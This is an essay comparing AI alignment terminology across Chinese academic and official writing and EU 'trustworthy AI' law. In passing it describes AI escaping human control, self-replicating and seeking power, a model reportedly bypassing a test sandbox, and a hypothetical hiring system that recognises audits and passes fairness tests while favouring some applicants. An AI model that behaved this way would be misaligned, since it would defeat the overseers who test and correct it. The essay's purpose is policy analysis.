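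*“Value Alignment” or “Reason Alignment”?* recommends aligning AI with people's reasons instead of their values, partly because theories that start from value have trouble accounting for duties. A promise, for instance, is a reason to act even when breaking it would produce slightly more of what people value. Starting from reasons may give a better account of morality, but people disagree about reasons too, so someone still has to decide whose reasons count.

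The philosopher Zhao Tingyang reportedly thinks it is dangerous to align AI with human values. In a June 2025 talk at Tsinghua University, he warned that aligning AI with human nature risks "human species suicide" because people are selfish, greedy and cruel, according to a social media post that quotes him in English (nfultz, 2026). The post is a weak source for his exact words. His worry is stronger if AI learns from how people behave than if it learns from how they think they should behave, though a model trained on human writing will probably learn some of both.

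### When people adapt to the machine

Most of these proposals assume that values pass from people to AI. Sun and Wang argue that they can also pass in the other direction, and call this reverse value alignment (逆向价值对齐, nìxiàng jiàzhí duìqí). They describe three stages:

- **Value deception** (价值欺骗): An AI appears aligned in tests. Nobody can see inside it well enough to check, and people accept it because they are eager to use it. Some companies make this worse by advertising ethical credentials that nobody has verified.
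- **Transfer of sovereignty** (主权让渡): People adapt to the AI, for example by phrasing their questions the way a program would, and gradually start to think that way too.
- **Reverse colonization** (逆向殖民): Society comes to favour ways of thinking that resemble the AI's.

The AI doesn't have to intend any of this. Sun and Wang compare the situation to Hegel's account of a master who comes to depend on a servant and so is in charge only in name.

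Sun and Wang offer little evidence that people's values have already shifted, and they concede that it is hard to confirm whether AI has values at all. Someone who types "flat two bedrooms near station" into a search box has adapted to a machine without changing their mind about anything important, so Sun and Wang need more evidence to infer a change in values from a change in phrasing.

Their remedy is to treat people and AI as two subjects (双主体) in balance, instead of a master and a tool. They write that the concept of duìqí already implies a structural balance, and that "value alignment" contains a metaphor that recognizes AI as a subject. The office sense of the word partly supports this, but duìqí is also used for aligning a paragraph in a word processor, and a paragraph is not a subject.

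Sun and Wang add that present AI is at most a "quasi-subject" and that its equality with people exists only as an idea. In practice, they would strictly limit its lifespan, abilities, resources and social influence. A "decay function" would gradually reduce a system's performance until it stopped working. They propose these limits because they think human values grew out of short and fragile lives, so an AI designed without such limits might never share them.

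*Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, the blog post that relays some of Liu Yongmou's criticism, raises a similar worry. If AI has to follow human rules, society may end up adapting to machines, and people may lose autonomy. The post also argues that different AIs need different targets, so a robot pet dog should be aligned with pet dogs and not with people. These points may not be Liu's own. A very doglike robot could bite visitors, which its owner would not want, so even here the target seems to be what people want from a dog.

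In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Yi Zeng's group in Beijing objects to the "unidirectional imposition of human values" in existing work on superalignment (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The group proposes that people and superintelligent AI deliberately shape their shared values together. This would start only once AI reached general intelligence or beyond, because earlier systems could not take part.

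The proposal combines outside oversight with an inner motive to behave well. For oversight, automated tools would search for cases where the AI's values differ from people's, and people would make the final decisions. To develop the motive, Zeng and colleagues would first give an AI a sense of itself and of the effects of its actions, then the ability to work out what others think and feel, and finally concern for them. They compare this to teaching a child, and want to start early, while people can still control the AI.

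Zeng and colleagues draw on the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming to explain what current AI lacks. In their account, an AI has neither good nor evil in it before training, and training on human data puts in both. Human feedback is supposed to teach it to tell them apart. But that requires understanding, and they think current systems only process information.

Zeng and colleagues want to give AI a say in the choice of values partly because they see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human ones, and expect it to ask for rights such as privacy and dignity. If they are right, people might do better to negotiate than to insist on their own values. But if an AI helps choose the values it is aligned to, it becomes harder to tell a misaligned AI from one with a good moral argument. The researchers would keep some red lines, such as human safety, non-negotiable. Enforcing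 these on an AI much cleverer than the people who set them is the original problem of superalignment. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI that is better at understanding people is better at deceiving them.

Several other Chinese researchers use similar language. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia proposes moving from value alignment to "value symbiosis" (价值共生), based on the principles of mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Liu Chao, who worked on both the psychologists' paper and Zeng's, had already written *From “Values Calibration” to “Shared Values Calibration”* (2023). The English title leaves unclear whether people and AI share the values or the work of calibrating them.

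"Two-way" alignment can be much more modest than this. Ji and colleagues use 双向价值对齐 ("two-way value alignment") for a method in which a machine learns people's preferences and hidden goals from their feedback, without anyone having to revise their morals.

### Wang Huanchao's "pseudo-concept"

Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, used to defend value alignment but calls it a pseudo-concept in a 2026 essay, which Zilan Qian published in an AI-generated English translation. The essay opens with OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded in May 2024, less than a year after launching it. Wang takes the lack of progress since then as a sign that engineering may never solve the problem. The end of one team is weak evidence for this, since companies also drop good ideas that cost too much.

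The essay makes three objections. The first is that nobody can define the values. Wang relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that liberty, equality, security and other ultimate values have no common measure, so conflicts between them are a permanent part of human life. Training on human feedback turns such conflicts into scores, and a written constitution for an AI turns them into rules.

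Second, humanity is not a single subject and has no elected spokesperson. In what Wang calls "value ghostwriting", a few private companies on the American West Coast write down values on everyone's behalf. When they write "fair", they have to choose between fair procedures and fair outcomes, and most of the people they speak for never hear about the choice.

The third objection is that alignment works in both directions. AI changes people's standards, such as their idea of good writing, while it learns from them. Sun and Wang argue something similar, but Wang Huanchao adds that one AI system can talk to hundreds of millions of people at once, while a person talks to a few thousand in a lifetime. Wang Huanchao supports several points with precise figures but mostly names the institutions behind them, not the studies, so readers can't easily check the figures.

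Wang concludes that what companies call alignment is mostly "alignment theatre", which calms the public as some airport security does. Wang would replace it with deliberation, in which the people affected keep discussing what they want from AI. Documents that claim to represent human values would have to name their authors, the people consulted and a procedure for settling conflicts. Companies would publish what they spend on alignment, and researchers from outside engineering would study how AI changes people. Wang would also remove "superintelligence" and "AGI" from public debate and concentrate on problems people can already observe.

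The objections are stronger against some senses of alignment than others. If values have no common measure, no AI can satisfy everyone's values at once. But almost everyone can agree that an AI should not seize power or fabricate invoices, and researchers can work on preventing this without a complete theory of value. Deliberation also doesn't replace alignment. If a citizens' assembly decides how an AI should handle medical questions, somebody still has to make the AI follow that decision. Audrey Tang's planned assemblies in Taiwan would combine deliberation with alignment. Wang's best point, about who should decide what AI is aligned to, would still hold if alignment worked perfectly.

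Qian, the translator, agrees strongly that humanity is not a single subject and that alignment is not one-way. But Qian writes in the notes that the criticism of alignment researchers is too harsh, since they are probably doing real and important work. Qian likes the idea of dropping vague words such as "AGI", but is unsure about governing only problems that have already appeared, because policy takes time and AI moves fast. Another writer replied under the translation that Wang has some legitimate frustrations but no better solution.

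### How Chinese are these arguments?

Most of them have close equivalents in English. Stefano Ermon and Roman Yampolskiy were already saying in 2017 that people disagree about values and that values change. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion close to Wang Huanchao's with a different argument. They argue that a fully aligned end state is impossible because nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model. *The message hidden within the pattern* even discusses a "reverse alignment problem", though the similarity to the phrase "reverse alignment" doesn't prove that the argument is the same.

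The Chinese authors also draw heavily on foreign theory. Gan and Peng use Binmore and Gabriel, Jin and Liu use Gabriel and Schwartz, and Wang Huanchao uses Berlin. Sun and Wang, who go furthest in treating AI as a subject, cite a book by Yampolskiy to support the idea that AI might deserve moral rights.

The classical quotations are more distinctive, but some arguments depend on them more than others. Zeng and colleagues don't need Wang Yangming to argue that current AI lacks understanding, whereas Gan and Peng rely on Confucius and Mozi for much of their evidence that natural justice is an ancient consensus. The argument from the word duìqí is harder to make in English, since few everyday uses of "alignment" imply balance.

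Qian suggests that Wang's complaint that alignment makes models less capable may be "a very China concern", since Chinese laboratories have less money and computing power to spare. Qian also finds that people in Chinese discussions often treat safety commitments as a way to make money, but adds that this isn't particular to China.

These writers do not divide neatly into a Chinese school and a Western one, or even into camps within China. Yang Yaodong and Chen Boyuan of Peking University co-wrote the survey that makes human control one of the four goals of alignment, but they also co-wrote Zeng and colleagues' paper, in which a superintelligence helps to choose the values.

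## The words Chinese officials use for AI risk

Chinese officials seldom use the word duìqí, though it is now common among scholars. They ask for AI that is ānquán (安全), which means both "safe" and "secure", and kěkòng (可控), "controllable". A committee that advises China's science ministry used both words in a set of governance principles in June 2019, years before duìqí became common in academic titles.

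### One word for safety and security

The 2019 committee wanted AI to be 安全可靠可控. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translated this as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" in *Translation* (2019). The translators needed the slash because English speakers usually separate accidents from attacks. It is a safety problem if the furniture company's bookkeeping assistant pays a timber yard twice by mistake, and a security problem if a thief tricks the assistant into paying a false invoice. A Chinese manager could call both 安全 problems, and the committee probably meant to cover both.

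Translating 安全 with a slash is accurate but hard to do consistently. DigiChina's translators put "safe" first in the preamble but "secure" first in the heading of the fifth principle, "Secure/safe and controllable". Under that heading, the same sentence refers to the "safety/security" of AI systems and then to "security assessment". The Chinese text uses 安全 every time, though an English reader might think the committee had changed its word.

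The characters before 安全 (ānquán) often show whether it means "safety" or "security". 网络安全 is cybersecurity, 数据安全 is data security and 国家安全 is national security, while 食品安全 is food safety. 人工智能安全 (AI ānquán) is harder to interpret, because people can attack an AI system, use it to attack others or build it badly. In *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), a state think tank, distinguishes AI ānquán from traditional cybersecurity and data security, partly because AI risks take more varied forms.

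When the compound doesn't show which translation fits, the harm the writer fears can help. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). "Security" is clearly the right translation there. When 安全 appears next to 可靠 (reliable) in a list of tests for a medical chatbot, "safety" is usually better.

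Sometimes neither "safety" nor "security" is broad enough to translate 安全. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that at a Politburo study session in February 2025, Xi Jinping placed AI risks under public security, next to disaster prevention, food and drug safety and cybersecurity. Chinese can use 安全 throughout that list, while English needs both words.

Chinese organizations have to choose their wording when they translate their own documents. In July 2025, a group led by CAICT presented industry commitments in Shanghai. IT之家 (2025) printed the Chinese and English texts together in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*.

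| Chinese | English version | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全承诺框架 (title) | "Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework" | AI ānquán commitments framework |
| 安全性和可靠性测试 | "safety and reliability evaluations" | Tests of ānquán and reliability |
| 基础设施安全 | "infrastructure security" | Infrastructure ānquán |
| 安全治理 | "safety, security and governance" | Ānquán governance |
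| 以人为本，智能向善 | "people-centered and aligned with the principle of AI for good" | Putting people first, intelligence directed towards good |

Most of these translation choices are sensible. But "safety, security and governance" turns one activity into three, and the last row uses "aligned" in English although duìqí does not appear in the Chinese. Someone who searched only the English version might conclude that the companies had promised something about alignment. The translators also had foreign readers in mind, since they changed 社会信任, "the trust of society", to "the trust of the international community".

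### Where duìqí does and doesn't appear

The Chinese text of those commitments doesn't contain duìqí. The 2019 committee didn't use it either, and wrote that AI development should 符合 (fúhé, "conform to") human values, ethics and morality. CAICT (2024) quotes a sentence from China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that gives the aim as improving AI's 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 (safety, reliability, controllability and fairness). *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan's (青原) November 2026 essay on global AI governance for the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, uses 安全 17 times and never uses duìqí. These texts are too few to show how often official Chinese as a whole uses duìqí, but they come from quite different authors and span seven years.

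The word "alignment" also appears in documents closer to technical work. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, circulated a draft plan of 24 AI standards in January 2025. According to Concordia AI, the plan included new standards for "safety alignment" and, separately, for loss of control. The committee also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of non-binding guidelines. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily report on the framework's second version, describes a new appendix that requires ultimate human control and "value alignment". The report is in English, so it does not show whether the drafters wrote 价值对齐, 价值观对齐 or something else.

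A draft AI law by Chinese scholars mentions the value alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities in all areas. The draft is not a government bill, so it is stronger evidence that legal scholars use the term than that lawmakers will adopt it. China was still researching broader AI legislation in August 2026, when a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that it was accelerating this work.

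Duìqí can also appear in the Party press when a scientist is speaking. In a discussion with Yi Zeng, who proposed "co-alignment", the Party newspaper People's Daily (人民日报 (2026)) printed that the real long-term challenge is 使超级人工智能与人类期望对齐, "to align super AI with human expectations". Qing Yuan describes nearly the same problem without using duìqí, saying that AI might develop 与人类预期不一致的目标, "goals inconsistent with human expectations". This phrase still uses the older word yīzhì ("consistent"), which the translator of the Asilomar principles used.

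Qing Yuan also has a phrase for value alignment, writing that people should use the common values of all humanity to 塑造人工智能的价值观, "shape AI's outlook on values". The phrase appears in a passage about exchange between civilizations, separate from the warning about goals. The essay treats an AI's goals as a question of ānquán and its values as a question of culture, while an English-speaking researcher would probably discuss both under "alignment".

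### Controllable by whom?

Kěkòng ("controllable") is less ambiguous than ānquán, but it doesn't mean the same as "aligned". A bookkeeping assistant is controllable if its owner can stop it, whatever it is trying to do, while an aligned assistant would not need stopping, at least in theory. Paul Christiano replaced the term "the AI control problem" with "alignment", but Chinese officials have kept the language of control, which has the advantage that a minister can ask for an off switch without defining human values.

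Ji and colleagues at Peking University list controllability as one of the four goals of alignment, so a Chinese computer scientist may read kěkòng ("controllable") as one part of alignment, while an official may treat it as the whole requirement.

Like "aligned", the word leaves something out. It doesn't specify who has control, which could be the user, the developer, the regulator or people in general. In Chinese technology policy, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") means that China doesn't rely on foreign suppliers, and a chip can meet that standard even if nobody has considered whether AI might escape control. The fuller phrase 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always remain under human control") is clearer because it specifies humans. The science ministry's advisers used it in a set of ethical norms in 2021, and Xi used it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

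### Content that offends state values

People outside China may use "alignment" for at least three things that worry Chinese officials. Suppose the furniture company also lets its assistant design the catalogue, and the assistant prints a map showing Taiwan as a separate country. The assistant might instead pay the wrong timber yard, or open bank accounts that only it can operate. A Chinese regulator could treat each of these as an ānquán problem, but they need different tests, and China's rules are stricter on some than on others.

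The map is the kind of problem that comes first in China's standard for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released the standard in March 2025, and it was due to take effect that November. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, a developer has to keep a 测试题库 (test question bank) of at least 2,000 questions, covering every kind of content the system generates, in every language the service supports. The developer puts these questions to the model, checks whether the answers are "safe" and updates the bank at least monthly.

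The answers must avoid 31 主要安全风险, which Colville translates as "main safety and security risks". Violations of "core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观) come first. They include threats to national security, support for extremists or terrorists, and anything that weakens social stability or national unity. Some of the other risks match international standards.

The headings resemble limits that Western companies also set, such as training chatbots not to promote terrorism, but what falls under them differs. Colville examined sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard helped write. In those samples, academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China can be a national security risk. The samples are a commercial supplement, not part of the standard, so they show how one well-informed group interprets it rather than what every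 developer must do.

Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. One question to three models is a small test, but it suggests that companies under the same rules set different limits on what their chatbots say.

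In one sense this is value alignment, because the model's answers have to match a published list of values chosen by the Party. The word for "values" in "core socialist values", 价值观, is the same one that Jin and Liu use in 价值观对齐. The developers may also use the same fine-tuning that American companies use to make a model harmless, so someone who objects that this isn't real alignment is objecting to the values and who chose them.

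### Reliable operation

Officials use less distinctive language for mistakes such as the wrong payment. The 2019 committee asked developers to make AI more transparent, explainable and reliable, and to build systems that others can audit and trace. In the 2025 industry commitments, companies promise to have dedicated teams attack their own models before release, and to test the reliability of large models in medicine, finance, law and other fields. These are ordinary engineering requirements, close to what Jha and colleagues call task reliability.

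China's AI Safety Governance Framework calls risks "inherent" when they come from the technology itself. These include biased training data, systems that nobody can explain and models that attackers can fool, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The 2025 version grades risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. It has five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A bookkeeping assistant in one furniture shop would presumably rank near the bottom, while the same model might rank much higher if it ran payments for a national bank.

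### Loss of control

The usual Chinese term for loss of control is 失控 (shīkòng), an everyday word that also describes a skidding car. It shares its second character with 可控 (kěkòng, "controllable"), so the terms for the danger and the remedy sound like opposites, unlike the English "misalignment" and "controllable".

TC260 first put an explicit scenario of this kind into the framework in September 2024. It wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, replicates, develops self-awareness and seeks power, and so competes with people for control. The September 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence beyond anyone's expectations, and included a new principle, 可信应用、防范失控, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

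This is close to what English-speaking researchers mean by takeover. The drafters don't need to call the system misaligned, because seeking power is bad enough whatever the purpose. Their remedies also focus mostly on control. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that human control comes first in the new appendix on trustworthy AI, where the drafters ask that people keep the final decision. In the framework, the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A one-click switch works only if the AI hasn't found a way around it, which a self-replicating system that has obtained outside resources might have done.

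The English phrase "loss of control" can also refer to risks other than AI competing with humanity for control. In 2025 the framework also warned of "loss of control" over what AI systems know about missiles and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The fear here is that a terrorist asks an AI for help, which could happen even if the AI is perfectly obedient. The regulator's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. That could mean little more than an assistant that keeps paying invoices after its owner has told it to stop.

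Commentators on the framework also mix these levels. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework guards the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The framework itself includes AI's effect on conventional views of employment, childbirth and education, which its drafters think challenges the traditional social order. Few English speakers would call a change in attitudes to childbirth an AI safety issue, but it fits easily under ānquán, which can cover social stability.

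The 2025 framework has been followed by a version 3.0, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) discussed in September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Xi and Donald Trump.

Qing Yuan's essay in Qiushi has the strongest wording. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of 脱离人类约束, "breaking away from human constraints", a scenario the 2024 framework placed in the future. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even pose major ānquán risks 威胁人类生存, "threatening human survival".

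The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan writes much more about poor countries' lack of computing power, slow and fragmented international rules, and unnamed countries that form exclusive clubs. But the sentence comes at the end of a list that runs from deepfakes through attacks on water and power systems to autonomous weapons, and it opens with 更令人警惕的是, "what is even more alarming". Qiushi's website reprinted the sentence word for word eleven days later in a shortened version of the essay, so its inclusion was probably deliberate.

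The essay also shows how the meaning of ānquán depends on the compound it appears in. Qing Yuan calls for 安全红线, ānquán red lines, and in the same paragraph condemns countries that stretch 国家安全, national security, to cover AI. If a translation used "security" for both, the author would seem to demand more security and complain about too much of it. "Safety red lines" avoids this, but it also makes the author sound more like a Western safety researcher.

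### An association with two names

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched what they described as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

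Unlike the Chinese name, the English name puts safety before development, omits "research" and calls the body an association rather than a network. A more literal translation had already appeared in September 2024, when Yi Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025). "Network" also describes the body better, because it links eight existing universities, laboratories and think tanks and is not a new agency.

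The word order in the group's names is weak evidence that it puts safety first for foreigners and development first at home, because development normally comes first in official Chinese. The standard phrase, which Qing Yuan also uses, is 统筹发展和安全, "coordinate development and ānquán". A Chinese name with safety in front would have sounded odd, much as "butter and bread" does in English. Officials also don't present the two as rivals. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes aren't under control.

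The choice of "safety" probably matters more to foreign readers than the word order. Translators could have called the association the "China AI Development and Security Research Network", which sounds like part of the defence establishment. The actual name includes the phrase "AI Safety", as in "AI Safety Institute", so foreign officials can see which of their own institutions to compare it with. This may well have been the purpose, since Singer and colleagues find that the association mainly represents China abroad.

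The comparison is only partly accurate. The British and American institutes test advanced models, while the association doesn't appear to, though some of its members do. Singer and colleagues suggest that one member, a centre for industrial development under the industry ministry, may be there to represent the development side. They also think the government backs the association mainly because it wants a place in global discussions, though some of the association's experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophe.

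### Political control or catastrophe?

Colville thinks Western researchers too readily assume that China shares their idea of AI safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an earlier version of the industry commitments, and Scott Singer saw a "strong similarity" to international thinking about catastrophic risk. Colville replies that ten of the signatories also had input into the testing standard, which puts core socialist values at the top. On this reading, ānquán in the pledge means chiefly what it means in the standard, and foreigners have read their own idea of safety into it.

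The overlap is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the pledge is only about politics. A company can promise to look for dangerous behaviour in AI agents and also make its chatbot avoid questions about Taiwan. The signatories promised research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and AI that controls robots, and that wording probably doesn't refer to censorship.

The risks that officials emphasized also appear to have changed over time. In Singer and colleagues' account, the government's immediate priority in the early 2020s was "content security", which meant keeping AI output within the Party's limits. The 2023 rules on generative AI were mostly about this too. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for an AI ānquán supervision system without specifying the risks, and placed it among public safety problems such as pandemics. The loss-of-control scenario followed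 that September. Officials did not need a new word for these changes, so a foreign reader who followed only the vocabulary would have missed them.

The rules the state enforces are a better guide than the words officials use. Before legally launching a chatbot in China, a company must file it with the regulator and meet the regulator's standards. Sheehan and Singer say that politically sensitive content has been the core driver of the country's binding AI rules. The framework that includes the loss-of-control scenario is not binding, although Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into technical standards quickly. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely in the near term. Colville's reading therefore better fits what developers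 must do today, although the other reading fits most of what officials have added since 2024.

The two concerns partly overlap. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's, so a government that cares mostly about its own power still has a reason to want working off switches. But a test for one concern is a poor test for the other. A model could answer all 2,000 questions in the bank acceptably and still escape its sandbox, the sealed environment where testers run it. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

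## Why European policy speaks of trustworthy AI

European Union policy mostly uses the term "trustworthy AI" where English-speaking researchers would speak of aligned AI. It also uses "human-centric AI", meaning AI that serves people and respects their rights. Neither term is a translation of "alignment". Both became established in 2018 and 2019, when officials and experts were working out how Europe could compete in AI in its own way. They apply to the companies involved with an AI system as much as to the system itself.

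### An expert group and its guidelines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group's two tasks were to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policies and investments, as its coordinator describes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019).

*Culture by design* (Hasselbalch, 2020) gives an insider's account, as Gry Hasselbalch was one of the group's 52 members. They included individual experts and representatives of interested organizations. At the first meeting, a Commission representative told them that "AI cannot be imposed on us". Europe was supposed to find a "third way" in what newspapers called a global AI race between the United States and China.

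The guidelines had the working title "Trusted AI", which the group changed to "Trustworthy AI". The new word describes the product itself, whereas people can trust a product even if it is bad. According to Hasselbalch, the members concluded that it wasn't enough for people to trust AI and that developers had to build trustworthiness into it. The debate in this account was between those two words, and "alignment" was not a candidate. Unlike alignment researchers, the group wanted to know what would make Europeans willing to use AI, and what European companies could offer that their better-funded competitors did not.

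The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements. People should stay in charge of an AI system and be able to oversee it, and the system should be safe and technically sound. The people responsible for it should protect privacy and manage data carefully, be open about how the system works, treat everyone fairly, consider society and the environment, and be accountable for the results.

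The group defined "human-centric" more philosophically, tracing it to human dignity and writing that the human being has "a unique and inalienable moral status of primacy". That primacy would rule out some of the Chinese proposals for treating people and AI as two subjects in balance, or for letting a superintelligence help choose the values it follows.

The Commission had around 700 expert groups at the time and rarely devoted an official communication to their advice, but it agreed almost at once to publish one supporting the guidelines' seven requirements. At the end of 2019, its new president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to put forward AI legislation within 100 days of taking office.

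### From guidelines to law

The Commission had not originally planned a new law. According to Smuha (2025) in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, it changed course because the expert group had pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organizations wanted mandatory rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a blueprint in February 2020 and a draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and the legislators signed the final text in June 2024.

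The EU's AI Act keeps the expert group's vocabulary. It opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose, and the first lists promoting the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI among its aims. Recital 27 names the group and its 2019 guidelines, but it calls the group's seven "requirements" "seven non-binding ethical principles". The change is accurate, since the guidelines never bound anyone, though a company reading only the recital would take them less seriously. The recital also explains six of the principles and only names the seventh, accountability, perhaps because so much of the Act is about who is responsible for what.

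The first big revision of the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), again gives the aim in its opening recital as promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI". The recital leaves out democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, which the original included, but omitting them from a recital doesn't repeal anything.

The obligations behind the phrase "trustworthy AI" changed more than the phrase itself. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

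### A hiring system under both terms

Suppose the furniture company buys a second AI system, this one to rank job applicants. It could be biased. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, mention a system Amazon used to sift CVs that turned out to be biased against women.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the hiring system | Overlap with alignment |
|---|---|---|
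| Human agency and oversight | A recruiter can question a ranking and overrule it | Large |
| Technical robustness and safety | An applicant can't reach the top by hiding instructions in a CV | Large |
| Privacy and data governance | The vendor handles applicants' data lawfully and keeps it accurate | Small |
| Transparency | Applicants know that an AI ranked them, and the company knows the system's limits | Partial |
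| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system doesn't mark women down | Large if the target is human values, small if it is the employer's wishes |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Someone considers the electricity used and the effect on the local job market | Small |
| Accountability | An identifiable person answers for a bad decision | Small |

The European list of requirements for trustworthy AI overlaps most with the four goals that Ji and colleagues at Peking University set for alignment. Oversight is close to their controllability, transparency to their interpretability, and both lists include robustness.

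Trustworthy AI is a broader requirement than alignment. Alignment concerns the system's aims and behaviour, while the guidelines also cover "the trustworthiness of all actors and processes" around it, so a good model used by a careless recruiter would not meet their standard.

The target is also more definite than "human values". It starts with existing law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and adds ethical principles and technical standards. People can look up the Charter, and judges have experience applying it, though it doesn't settle every question about hiring.

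Legislators choose most of this target, and standards bodies fill in the technical details. This partly answers Wang Huanchao's complaint that private companies choose everyone's values. The target still isn't universal, since European legislators represent Europeans, but foreign companies must meet it to sell in the EU.

"Untrustworthy" suggests a dishonest supplier or a shoddy product. It is a stronger word than "not aligned", but few readers would take it to mean that people might lose control of a machine.

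### Harm without misalignment

If the hiring system works exactly as intended but the vendor sells the rejected applicants' CVs to an advertising firm, the applicants have a good reason to complain, even though there is no misalignment to fix. The privacy requirement covers this case.

European rules also put duties on the "deployer", the company that uses a system someone else built. Smuha lists hiring tools among the high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The furniture company, as deployer, would have to follow the vendor's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. It probably wouldn't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before use, since that duty falls mainly on public authorities and on firms that assess people's credit or price their insurance.

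The Act also bans some systems regardless of how well they do what their owners want. For example, it prohibits employers in most cases from using AI to recognize employees' emotions from their faces.

Trustworthy AI also differs from alignment in covering environmental impact. Under the AI Act's Recital 27, companies should develop and use AI in a "sustainable and environmentally friendly manner". How well a model is aligned doesn't depend on how much electricity it uses.

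The Act also offers a rejected job applicant more recourse than "alignment" does. An applicant who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority, and fines under the Act go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A complaint does not itself provide compensation, so the applicant may also need existing discrimination law, which the Act leaves in place.

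Privacy, a clean environment and redress are human values too, as supporters of value alignment could point out, and a broad enough reading of alignment includes them all. But even that reading wouldn't specify what the vendor, the furniture company and the applicant owe one another.

### Passing tests with the wrong aim

Smuha calls the AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart". Product safety works well for kettles because the kettles sold behave the same way as the one tested. An AI system may behave differently in use if it can detect when it is being tested.

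A much more capable hiring system might be able to tell when it is being tested. Suppose training has left it with the aim of keeping managers from complaining, and managers complain least about new colleagues who resemble them. The system recognizes the invented applications that auditors send and ranks those fairly, but among real applicants it favors those who resemble the managers. It still passes every fairness test, and its documentation is in order.

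The seven requirements help a little here. A recruiter with the power to overrule the system could correct it if they noticed the pattern. Recital 27 explains robustness as coping with problems, resisting people who try to alter the system for unlawful purposes and minimizing unintended harm, but in this example the threat comes from the system itself rather than from such people. None of the seven directly addresses what an AI is trying to do. The Act does define an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", so its drafters knew that an objective might not be written down.

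The gap was reasonable in 2019, when systems on the market could not do anything like this. It matters more for AI agents that run for days and can work out that they are in a test.

### Why lawyers might prefer the European term

Law binds people and companies, so a court can fine a vendor for keeping no logs but can't order a model to have better values. A workable rule must therefore give someone a specific task that an outsider can check, such as "keep records of how the system ranked applicants." The instruction "align the system with human values" neither sets a specific task nor gives an outsider a way to check whether it was done.

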